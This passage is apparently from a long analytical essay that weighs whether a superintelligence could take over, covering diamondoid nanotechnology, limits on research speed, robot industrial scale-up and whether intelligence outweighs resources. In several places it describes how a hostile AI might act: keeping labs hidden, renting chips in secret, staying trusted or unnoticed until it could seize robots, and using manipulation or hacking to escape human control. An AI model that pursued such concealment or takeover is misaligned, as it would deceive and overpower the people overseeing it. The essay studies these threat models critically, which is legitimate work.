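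Cells even rely on different physical effects than Drexler's machines would. In *NanoDebate*, the record of a nanotechnology debate in Nottingham, one speaker explains that biological machines work in a liquid so viscous at their scale that inertia is almost negligible, and that surrounding molecules constantly hit them at random. Cells use this random motion to carry parts to the places where they fit. Parts would not drift into place in a vacuum, so Drexler's conveyors and arms would have to do all the transport.

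A ribosome's 55 or so proteins and several strands of RNA will assemble themselves in a test tube, as the National Research Council notes, but only other ribosomes can make those proteins. Anyone who wants to build a diamondoid assembler faces a similar problem, but has no existing assembler to start with.

Some of the limits on cells come from evolution rather than chemistry. Researchers have found or engineered enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life, and they have fitted a protein motor with a chemical switch. Biology is thus good evidence that redesigned organisms and protein machines could make many things no cell makes today, though from a narrower range of materials than Drexler's nanofactory and probably far more slowly. Drexler himself suggested in 2003 that engineers begin this way, using self-assembled machines in solution to gain limited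 control over where molecules go, then using that control to build stiffer and more capable machines.

### The trouble with diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal investigated what happened when researchers tried to carry out the plan. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s. They expected to have large-scale, parallel programmable assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational.

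One of these papers describes simulations of a tool for laying a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonds readily to the surface, lowering the energy by about 3 electronvolts, but pulling the tool away then takes about 5 electronvolts. A machine could supply that much, but the pair may come away with the tool instead, because that takes less energy. In the simulations, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two such tools would also fuse if their tips met. These results illustrate Smalley's sticky-fingers objection for one particular design. A later paper reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

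Experiments went no better. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who had publicly criticised Drexler's programme, agreed to try mechanosynthesis on diamond but gave up after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms of that surface, and without an image he couldn't tell whether a placement had worked. His team moved to silicon and made a tiny switch that a probe could flip by force. titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

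Whether a small piece of diamond is stable depends on its shape and on what covers its surface. This weakens one objection to diamond machinery, in which a critic argued that the surface of a very small diamond sphere spontaneously turns into graphite. A reply in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the counterexample of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its outer bonds. Adamantane can melt at 270 degrees and recrystallise without becoming graphite.

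Friction is a more serious objection. Some of the best real bearings at this scale are nested carbon nanotubes, and they seem to have orders of magnitude more friction than Drexler calculated for his designs. Extra friction produces extra heat, and a factory that can't shed its heat has to slow down. That would undermine the claimed throughput, but it wouldn't rule out a slower nanofactory that could copy itself.

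### What laboratories can do in 2026

Experiments have since made part of titotal's account out of date. In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat sample and measures a tiny current between them. The company reversed this arrangement by standing the tools on the flat surface and moving the workpiece toward them. The tools are tall molecules that each hold a pair of carbon atoms, and the workpiece is a silicon chip with a flat top. The chip repeatedly approaches and withdraws, going 50 picometres deeper each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. The microscope takes an image after each increase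 in depth to show whether the tool has changed.

In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, described similar work on bare silicon, without the layer of hydrogen. The tools could either add carbon to the surface or remove silicon from it. A third paper, in July, described making carbon pairs on silicon by a different method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene. This gave the company an independent check that it had identified the features in its images correctly.

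The experiments answer the sticky-fingers objection, since a tool can evidently release carbon where the operator wants it. They also add the first few confirmed entries to Smalley's short list, but that list still has to grow a great deal, and all the new results come from one company with an interest in the outcome. Damian Allis, one of the scientists involved, goes too far when he writes on the web page *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that the company has resolved a feasibility debate more than three decades old. Future Timeline (2026), a website that follows new technology, noted in June that the first paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

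The conditions were also far from those of a factory. The company worked at four degrees above absolute zero, where the formula above puts thermal displacement at about a ninth of its room-temperature size, and it built on silicon, which is much easier to image than diamond. The largest gap is in speed. At one carbon pair a minute, a single microscope would take nearly four years to place the four million atoms of Drexler's arm, while his devices would place them in a few seconds.

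Slow progress since 1992 is weaker evidence against molecular manufacturing than it seems, because few people worked on it. Rintamaki reports that almost all the money of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative went to Smalley's kind of nanotechnology and that Drexler's 2007 roadmap got no funding. One programme continued with private money. Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and in 2017 the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. The June paper has more than fifty authors, including Freitas and Merkle. Still, the firm took 18 years to get from theory to its first published placements of carbon, and a self-copying factory is a much larger project.

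Machines that work in water have advanced further. Researchers can fold DNA into cubes, spheres and tiny flasks, and one team used a DNA device against tumours in mice. Protein design has moved faster still. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and in 2025 his group reported using AI to help design enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond. These results are progress on the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, making proteins to order. They are little evidence that the later stages would work, because none of these molecules can add carbon to a rigid solid at a chosen point. titotal also doubts that a "wiggly" biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

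### What Yudkowsky and Soares need from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that ends with a superintelligence using artificial ribosomes and "tiny molecular machines". They describe these technologies as speculative best guesses on the book's companion page, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* They are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits, whatever form it took, and they add that it doesn't matter how close.

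Readers of titotal's post argued over whether such a claim still holds if its examples fail. One objected that human researchers' difficulties are weak evidence about what a far more capable mind could do. Another replied that people who have repeatedly offered the same mechanism should become at least somewhat less confident in their conclusion if that mechanism turns out to be infeasible. The second reader is right, particularly since Yudkowsky had presented diamondoid machines as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. But they should become only modestly less confident, because diamond is one material among a vast number, and artificial ribosomes, the book's example, are much closer to things that already exist.

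The choice of example matters more for how long a superintelligence would need human industry. With a working nanofactory, it could stop needing human industry within days or weeks. Engineered cells and ordinary robots might also make it independent, but it would need the continued cooperation of the people who run the mines, power stations and chip plants until it had replaced those facilities one by one.

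## How fast could a superintelligence turn ideas into working technology?

CBN Nano Technologies took 18 years to place its first carbon atoms. A superintelligence might have needed far less time. How much less depends on how much of those years the researchers spent on design, which a fast mind can do almost at once, and how much they spent on physical steps like waiting for a microscope to cool, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. Production would then still require factories, metal and power, however good the design.

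### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky has long held that people underestimate how much a good reasoner could learn from very little evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Even a short video holds millions of bits, and people use hardly any of them.

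The point about information is sound. Suppose a million theories are equally likely, and a researcher can choose observations that each rule out half of those that remain. Twenty observations are then enough to find the right theory, whereas testing the theories one at a time would take about half a million tests on average.

But an observation only helps to choose between theories if they predict different results. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction for the falling apple by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to record. Yudkowsky claims only that his reasoner could put relativity on its list, not that it could confirm it. To tell the two theories apart, astronomers used precise records of Mercury's orbit, which they already had, and photographs of starlight bending near the Sun, which required an expedition to an eclipse in 1919. A superintelligence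 in 1900 could have used the Mercury data immediately, but it would have had to wait for an eclipse to check the starlight.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and founding editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, or get from past nuclear experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day, because someone has to do new experiments and these take time. This is a good argument against the view that thinking is enough, but it is weaker when applied to a superintelligence that can order experiments and choose them well.

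Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a more detailed account of what would hold such a system back. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks five things would still limit it:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster because a clever researcher is waiting, and each experiment often builds on the last.
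- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- Human institutions cause delay, through clinical trials, for example, or people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical law forbids some things outright.

A hostile system would face slightly different limits. Amodei includes human institutions in his list partly because a well-behaved AI would respect them. An AI that didn't care about people could skip clinical trials, but it would have to hide its laboratories or persuade people to run them, which might take more time than skipping the trials saved.

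Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design an instrument to collect the missing data. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His main evidence is that the same few people often make them, and that many came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

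The CRISPR case supports him less than it seems to. In the 1980s, biologists knew only that some bacteria had odd repeated sequences in their DNA. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that the sequences help protect bacteria against viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed five years later. A better mind might have guessed the function much earlier, but it would still have had to test the guess and then find out which proteins cut the DNA.

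In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter makes the opposite complaint, doubting that anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That's fair, but the lack of proof that a superintelligence couldn't work fast isn't enough to show that it would.

### How much the waiting matters

A simple formula shows how much depends on the experiments. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on experiments nobody can hurry, and suppose that everything else becomes 1,000 times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

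1/(s + (1 − s)/1000).

Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made a similar argument about computers with many processors.

| Share of time on experiments | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |

If half of CBN's 18 years went on experiments that nobody could have sped up, even an infinitely fast thinker would have needed nine years. Thinking a thousand times faster would speed up a project nearly as much as thinking a million times faster, unless experiments took up less than about one percent of the original time. Beyond a thousandfold gain, a cleverer system helps mainly if it can make do with less experimentation.

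The formula also shows how demanding DeepMind's definition of superintelligence is. A system that does ten years' work in one year can spend at most a tenth of the original time on experiments it can't shorten. Amodei predicts a similar gain in biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is in effect assuming that AI could reduce the waiting in biology to a tenth of the original time or less.

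There are several ways to do that. The most obvious is to choose experiments better, as in the example with a million theories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that when thinking is plentiful and laboratory time is scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

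Running experiments in parallel also saves time. Twenty independent month-long experiments take 20 months in sequence and one month in parallel. Even when each experiment depends on the previous result, a laboratory can sometimes save time by running the follow-up experiments for every possible result at once. For a chain of ten steps with two possible results each, this requires 1,023 experiments instead of ten. The laboratory also has to know the possible results in advance, and the most informative experiments are often those with results nobody had thought of.

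Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, work that would have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. In a new field without such data, someone has to collect it first.

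If experiments take up half of a project's time and a superintelligence does the rest almost instantly, the project goes twice as fast. If better choices of experiments, parallel runs and simulation together also make the experiments ten times shorter, it goes about 20 times as fast. But some experiments can only be shortened so far. A study of whether a treatment extends the lives of mice takes years, because mice live for years.

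A superintelligence that wanted power could avoid many of the fields where progress is slow. It might have much less use for a cure for ageing than for engineered bacteria, which multiply quickly, or software, where many tests take seconds. The average speed of science therefore matters less to the argument than how soon the superintelligence could develop any one technology good enough to gain power.

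### Mathematics and laboratories in 2026

Mathematics is the field where s is closest to zero, and AI has advanced very quickly there. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof that solutions of a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the advantage of quantum computers. OpenAI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Next Web* reported on 6 October that the batch contained 722 manuscripts and that OpenAI had warned of possible errors in those without Lean proofs.

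Some items on the list are only candidates, such as two attempts to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof in minutes or hours, so an AI can find out whether it succeeded and try again without waiting for anything outside the data centre. Without a formal proof, human experts have to read the argument, and hundreds of manuscripts will take them a long time.

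There is nothing comparable in laboratory science so far. The nearest item on the same list is a system in which groups of AI agents propose and rank new medical uses for existing drugs. Someone then has to test these hypotheses on cells, animals and patients.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the episode is weak evidence that AI can replace laboratory work, because the group had already done much of the slow work. Claude may still have contributed an important idea. Measuring that contribution would require knowing what the group had worked out before it consulted Claude and how much longer the discovery would have taken without the model.

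The formula predicts this difference between mathematics and biology, but the difference may also have other causes. AI companies train their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and few models have directly controlled a well-equipped laboratory. Some of the gap may close when more of them do.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI systems can do the cognitive work of human researchers, the world will probably see a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They point out that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. This is because the amount of hardware for running them grows 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of hardware can run ten times as many. If those trends continued until AI research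 effort matched the human total, it would very soon far exceed it.

More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, and their model includes two reasons why. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate one another's work. Economists usually write this as

growth of technology per year ∝ R^λ / A^β,

where R is research effort and A is the level of technology already reached. A λ below 1 stands for duplicated effort, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress.

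A rough check gives a similar number. At 4 percent a year, research effort grows 50-fold in a century, and on this model it must grow that much just to keep progress steady. Covering the same ground ten times as fast would take ten times that effort by the end, or about 500 times the starting level. Allowing for duplicated work would raise the figure.

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they report that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also find that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

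This work gives little reason to doubt a technology explosion, though people often cite it against the idea. If research productivity halves every 13 years, effort has to grow about 200-fold over a century to keep progress steady, and about 2,000-fold to fit that century's progress into a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after it matches the human total. That growth combines a thousandfold increase in hardware with a ten-thousandfold gain in efficiency, and the efficiency gain alone would be enough.

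Experiments are a more serious problem for the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by raising the required growth in effort another tenfold, to about 10,000-fold. But this assumes that more thinking can substitute for experiments, only less efficiently. If a fifth of the time in a field goes on experiments that nobody can shorten, progress there can't speed up more than fivefold, however much effort grows.

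MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by noting that the overall rate of progress is an average. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance enough to make up a century's worth. They consider a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not", which seems reasonable for the average. The forecast is less helpful for judging whether a superintelligence could get one particular technology, such as a self-copying factory, because a breakthrough in number theory can't replace an experiment that the factory's designer needs, so it doesn't apply to every item on Bostrom's list of mature technologies.

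### Does AI research already speed itself up?

The growth in AI research effort might accelerate if better AI makes AI research more productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says AI is speeding up the company's development work, but that no system can yet design and build its own successor without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the process has become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stopped growing.

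Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. A model gains about one point on the index, by their figures, when its algorithms become roughly 15 percent more efficient. Each point therefore has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, or the next point will take longer than the last. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. That is below the 15 percent needed, though they think the figure has been rising.

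The 15 percent threshold is sensitive to its assumptions, which are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research inputs also triple. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. Substituting that estimate alone lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the process would already be sustaining itself. But research inputs may also have grown faster than the threefold rate assumed here, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

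Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The most reasonable reading is that the process is probably not yet self-sustaining but could be close, and that nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say how close.

Experiments are a bottleneck in AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to the final training of products. These experiments need chips, which take time to make, but they don't have to wait for cells to grow, so a company can run more of them by buying more hardware. If AI can improve only some of a system's algorithms, the others will eventually limit progress, just as experiments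 do in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a "growth spurt".

They also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from those useful in the rest of the economy. An AI might become superb at optimising code, where it can check its own results, without getting much better at running a chemistry laboratory or a mine. AI research could then accelerate for years while robots and factories developed at about their present speed.

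### From one million robots to ten billion

A superintelligence gains little power over the physical world from a technology that nobody has built. In a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

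In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this could happen in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the manual work, and a fully automated set of factories could copy itself about once a year with present-day production technology. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, though this idea faces the same doubts as molecular manufacturing.

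Growing from one million robots to ten billion, somewhat more than one for every person alive, is a 10,000-fold increase. That takes a little over 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192.

| Time for the robot population to double | Time from one million to ten billion |
|---|---|
| Two years | 27 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| Six months | 7 years |
| One week | 3 months |

One detailed calculation supports the estimate of one year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, along with data on the equipment each industry owns. He calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced every worker and all output went back into expanding production. He estimates that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years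 when construction time for buildings is included.

Today's economy can't grow nearly that fast, because a new factory is useless without people to staff it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could produce their own workers, it would make sense to reinvest far more. By Binder's figures, a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If half of all output went to human consumption, the doubling time would still be only 20 months.

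Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and the robots. This makes his estimate conservative in one respect, because better machines would copy themselves faster. But he also assumes that the robots already work as well as people and that an economy designed for rapid growth already exists. In his model, getting from the present economy to that one takes several years. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

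### What could slow the factories down

The beginning is the slowest part, because people still have to build the first robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but growth from such a low base is weak evidence of future growth. If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

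A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take less than a year. Most parts for humanoid robots are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The world makes enough suitable reducers each year for about 500,000 humanoids, if none went to other uses.

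Wartime production shows how fast factories can grow when governments give them priority. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, or a doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry, even with enormous government spending. Denain and Rivière assume that humans manage the expansion, so a superintelligence might do better. It could schedule deliveries, redesign parts to avoid scarce components and train workers more quickly, but it would still have to wait for physical processes such as concrete setting.

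Raw materials seem to be a minor obstacle. At 60 kilograms each, ten billion robots would weigh 600 million tonnes, about a third of the steel the world makes in a year. The factories and power stations supporting them would weigh far more, and the economy would have to mine poorer ores as it grew. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion* (2026) that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne after the first few doublings. Mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lengthen the doubling time by only about a week.

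Energy is a harder problem. Building enough machinery for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate, though that might not deter a system that didn't depend on the climate. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Binder assumes that each robot draws about a kilowatt, so ten billion would need 10 terawatts, roughly three times the electricity the world generates now. Supplying them on top of current demand would require the grid to grow about fourfold, which takes six years on Binder's schedule. That delay is no great obstacle if the robot population needs 13 years to reach ten billion, but it would be a major one if robots doubled every few months.

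Readers of the longer post suggested that computer chips could be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could compensate for slow chip plants by building more of them early. One reader doubted that money could speed up such a complicated supply chain, and suggested that the problem might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. The reader has a point, because input–output tables measure purchases in dollars, and a machine that makes up a tiny share of spending can still be indispensable. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to make. Another reader suggested that robots could make do with older kinds of chip, which are much easier to produce in quantity.

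Tasks that machines can't do would limit production much as experiments limit research. Binder points out that if people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. The outcome depends on which tasks remain. People who have lost other jobs could easily learn to inspect welds, but they couldn't all become specialists in repairing lithography machines.

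Binder doubts that regulation could stop the expansion for long, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that refused them. That argument applies to owners who want growth and can build openly. Denain and Rivière think that making ten million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of car plants. A superintelligence that had to keep its plans secret could hardly build these without people asking who had ordered them. It could instead wait for people to build the robots for their own reasons and take control of them later, but it would have to remain trusted, or at least unnoticed, during the years of construction.

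## Does greater intelligence beat greater resources?

While a superintelligence waited for people to build its robots, governments and companies would own almost everything it needed, including power stations, chips, money and weapons. The third of the five claims is that a large enough lead in intelligence would make up for this, allowing the system to acquire the resources it needed before anyone took away those it already had.

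### How one ability could lead to the others

Bostrom thinks a system could start with one or two of his six "cognitive superpowers" and use them to gain the rest. *Superintelligence 8* lists what each ability would contribute to an attempt to take control. The table adds one way a system could use each ability to gain others.

| Ability | Use in a struggle for control | How it could lead to other abilities |
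|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Becoming more capable at everything else | It can build whatever skill it lacks, such as social skill |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | It can work out which ability to acquire next |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | It can get AI researchers to improve it |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money, escaping human control | Stolen hardware can run more copies |
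| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Inventions bring in money and better computers |
| Economic productivity | Paying for the takeover | Money buys computing power and human help |

Most of these conversions need hardware or other people's cooperation. Suppose a system with great commercial skill secretly earned a billion dollars. At two dollars an hour per chip, it could rent about 57,000 advanced AI chips for a year. That is a lot of computing for a system acting in secret, but the largest AI companies each use several times as much, and the supplier might ask who the customer was. The first conversions are the easiest, because the system needs little and nobody is looking for it. It would be much harder to go unnoticed while building an ability greater than the rest of the world's, which is what Bostrom means by a superpower.

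The scheme also assumes that an AI good at many separate tasks would be good at combining them. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three different senses, including the ability to do most cognitive tasks that humans can do and a quantity measurable on a single scale. A system could match people at most individual tasks and still be poor at running a campaign against an opponent who was watching for it.

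### Losing to a method nobody foresaw

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but, as Bostrom points out, their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. No gorilla could have prepared for rifles or logging roads, because gorillas had no concept of either. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be in a similar position against a superintelligence. A person playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. If they could predict those moves, they would play as well as Stockfish does.

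Yudkowsky and Soares expect the biggest surprises in fields whose rules people understand least, such as the workings of the human brain. Yudkowsky has often used the example of sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. A craftsman who managed to build it would still be astonished when cold air came out, because nobody then knew that a gas cools as it expands.

This is a good reason not to feel safe just because we can't think of how a superintelligence would win. But people can be sure of losing to Stockfish only because many games have shown how large the gap in skill is and both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish started without its queen, a grandmaster would expect to win. The argument works only if the gap in skill is large enough to outweigh the gap in resources, which is the point in dispute. The craftsman also had to build the air conditioner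 before it could surprise anyone. A superintelligence could avoid this delay by working through software or persuasion, so those methods matter most for a system that has no factories yet.

### Brains, tools and numbers

For hundreds of thousands of years, early humans had hardly more power over the world than chimpanzees. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman credit the scientific revolution with raising the world's output about 10,000-fold, though people's brains were no better than those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They compare Newton with Archimedes, who may have been just as clever but lived earlier and had far less of other people's work to build on. On this view, language, writing and large numbers of cooperating people made humans powerful, and individual intelligence stopped being the bottleneck long ago.

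The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan raise a broader objection on similar grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that debates about AI should focus on power instead of intelligence. People get most of their power from tools, including AI, so the relevant comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better algorithm wouldn't give an AI a bank account, a laboratory or permission to use either.

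*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that this comparison can hardly favour the AI, because every improvement in AI also makes the people who use it more capable. The logic is right, since people with superintelligent tools are at least as capable as a superintelligence if the tools do what people want. But the dispute is about a system that pursues its own aims, and people can't count that system among their tools. They would have to rely on other AI systems that did what people wanted and were nearly as capable.

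It also says that powerful people make up for the limits of their own intelligence by hiring clever people, and that computers could do the same. On this account, money and authority matter largely because they give access to other people's intelligence. That is true of a company that hires physicists but less true of an army, whose commander also needs fuel, ammunition and soldiers who obey.

The argument from culture is also less reassuring than it seems, because AI systems can pass on what they learn too, and their numbers can grow much faster. Training a human physicist takes more than twenty years, while copying a trained AI takes minutes once there is a computer to run it. In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen of its AI agents had together built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticize Google for releasing neither the code nor the full instructions,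 which ran to thousands of lines, and say the agents may have copied from existing systems. They still count the experiment as further evidence that teams of agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

Copies do have weaknesses that a human population lacks. A thousand copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so they would often fail to catch each other's mistakes. They would also need a thousand times as much computing power as a single copy. Copies can share the results of an experiment instantly, but somebody still has to run it.

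Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest argument is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. A company has to redesign its work, train its staff and satisfy regulators before a new AI makes much difference. But in their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they say that an attacker can cause harm without going through this process. They meant human attackers, but the same holds for a hostile AI. The slow spread of AI through the economy would limit how much such a system controlled at the start, but it wouldn't slow down a theft.

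### Does skill help less with longer plans?

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could become far better than all humans in many fields. They doubt this would help it much with plans that take years and involve many people, because such plans soon run into events nobody can predict. On their view, AI would be an excellent engineer, whose work others can check when it is done, but only a slightly better chief executive than a human.

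They imagine two companies, one run by an AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They argue that for an AI to take control of the world, companies like the first would have to beat companies like the second by a wide margin. They think the margin would be small or zero.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence is a study of Swedish men that compares army entrance test scores across occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on quick reasoning, the leaders of large organisations would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the average.

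The same figures show that scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest. So intelligence may well help leaders, along with factors such as contacts, ambition and luck. The study covers only the range of human ability, so we can't infer from it how well a leader would do if they could read every document in the company each morning and talk to every employee at once.

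Barak and Edelman's second reason concerns training. An AI that learns from rewards must sometimes succeed to learn anything. If each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the AI will avoid every dead end in about 37 percent of attempts at a 100-step task, but in only about one in 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try another move, but nobody can replay a political campaign from an earlier point.

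AI agents now complete software projects that take many hours, so Barak and Edelman's 2022 claim that this kind of training had had very limited success outside games is out of date. But a program can easily retry a software task, so the difficulty may remain for plans that take years. Human leaders face the same difficulty. A general fights few wars and a founder starts few companies, so both rely on general skill and on reading about other people's attempts, which an AI could also do.

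A reader of their essay objected more simply that the AI needs only one strategy that works. An AI that was usually no better than a human at long-range planning could still be dangerous if it found one plan made mostly of short steps, like breaking into a computer or persuading a particular person. The hacking and technology research that Bostrom describes are skills of this kind. Barak and Edelman consider them jobs for engineers rather than leaders, but a system that controlled the machines a society depended on would still have power over that society's leaders.

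### Chess without a knight

Chess at odds, where the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, measures how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In games between equal armies, humans have no chance. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives ratings above 3600 for the best engines, against a human record of 2882 by Magnus Carlsen. By the standard formula, a player rated 718 points lower should score

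1/(1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

points per game, or about one draw in 32 games. This is only a rough estimate, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines.

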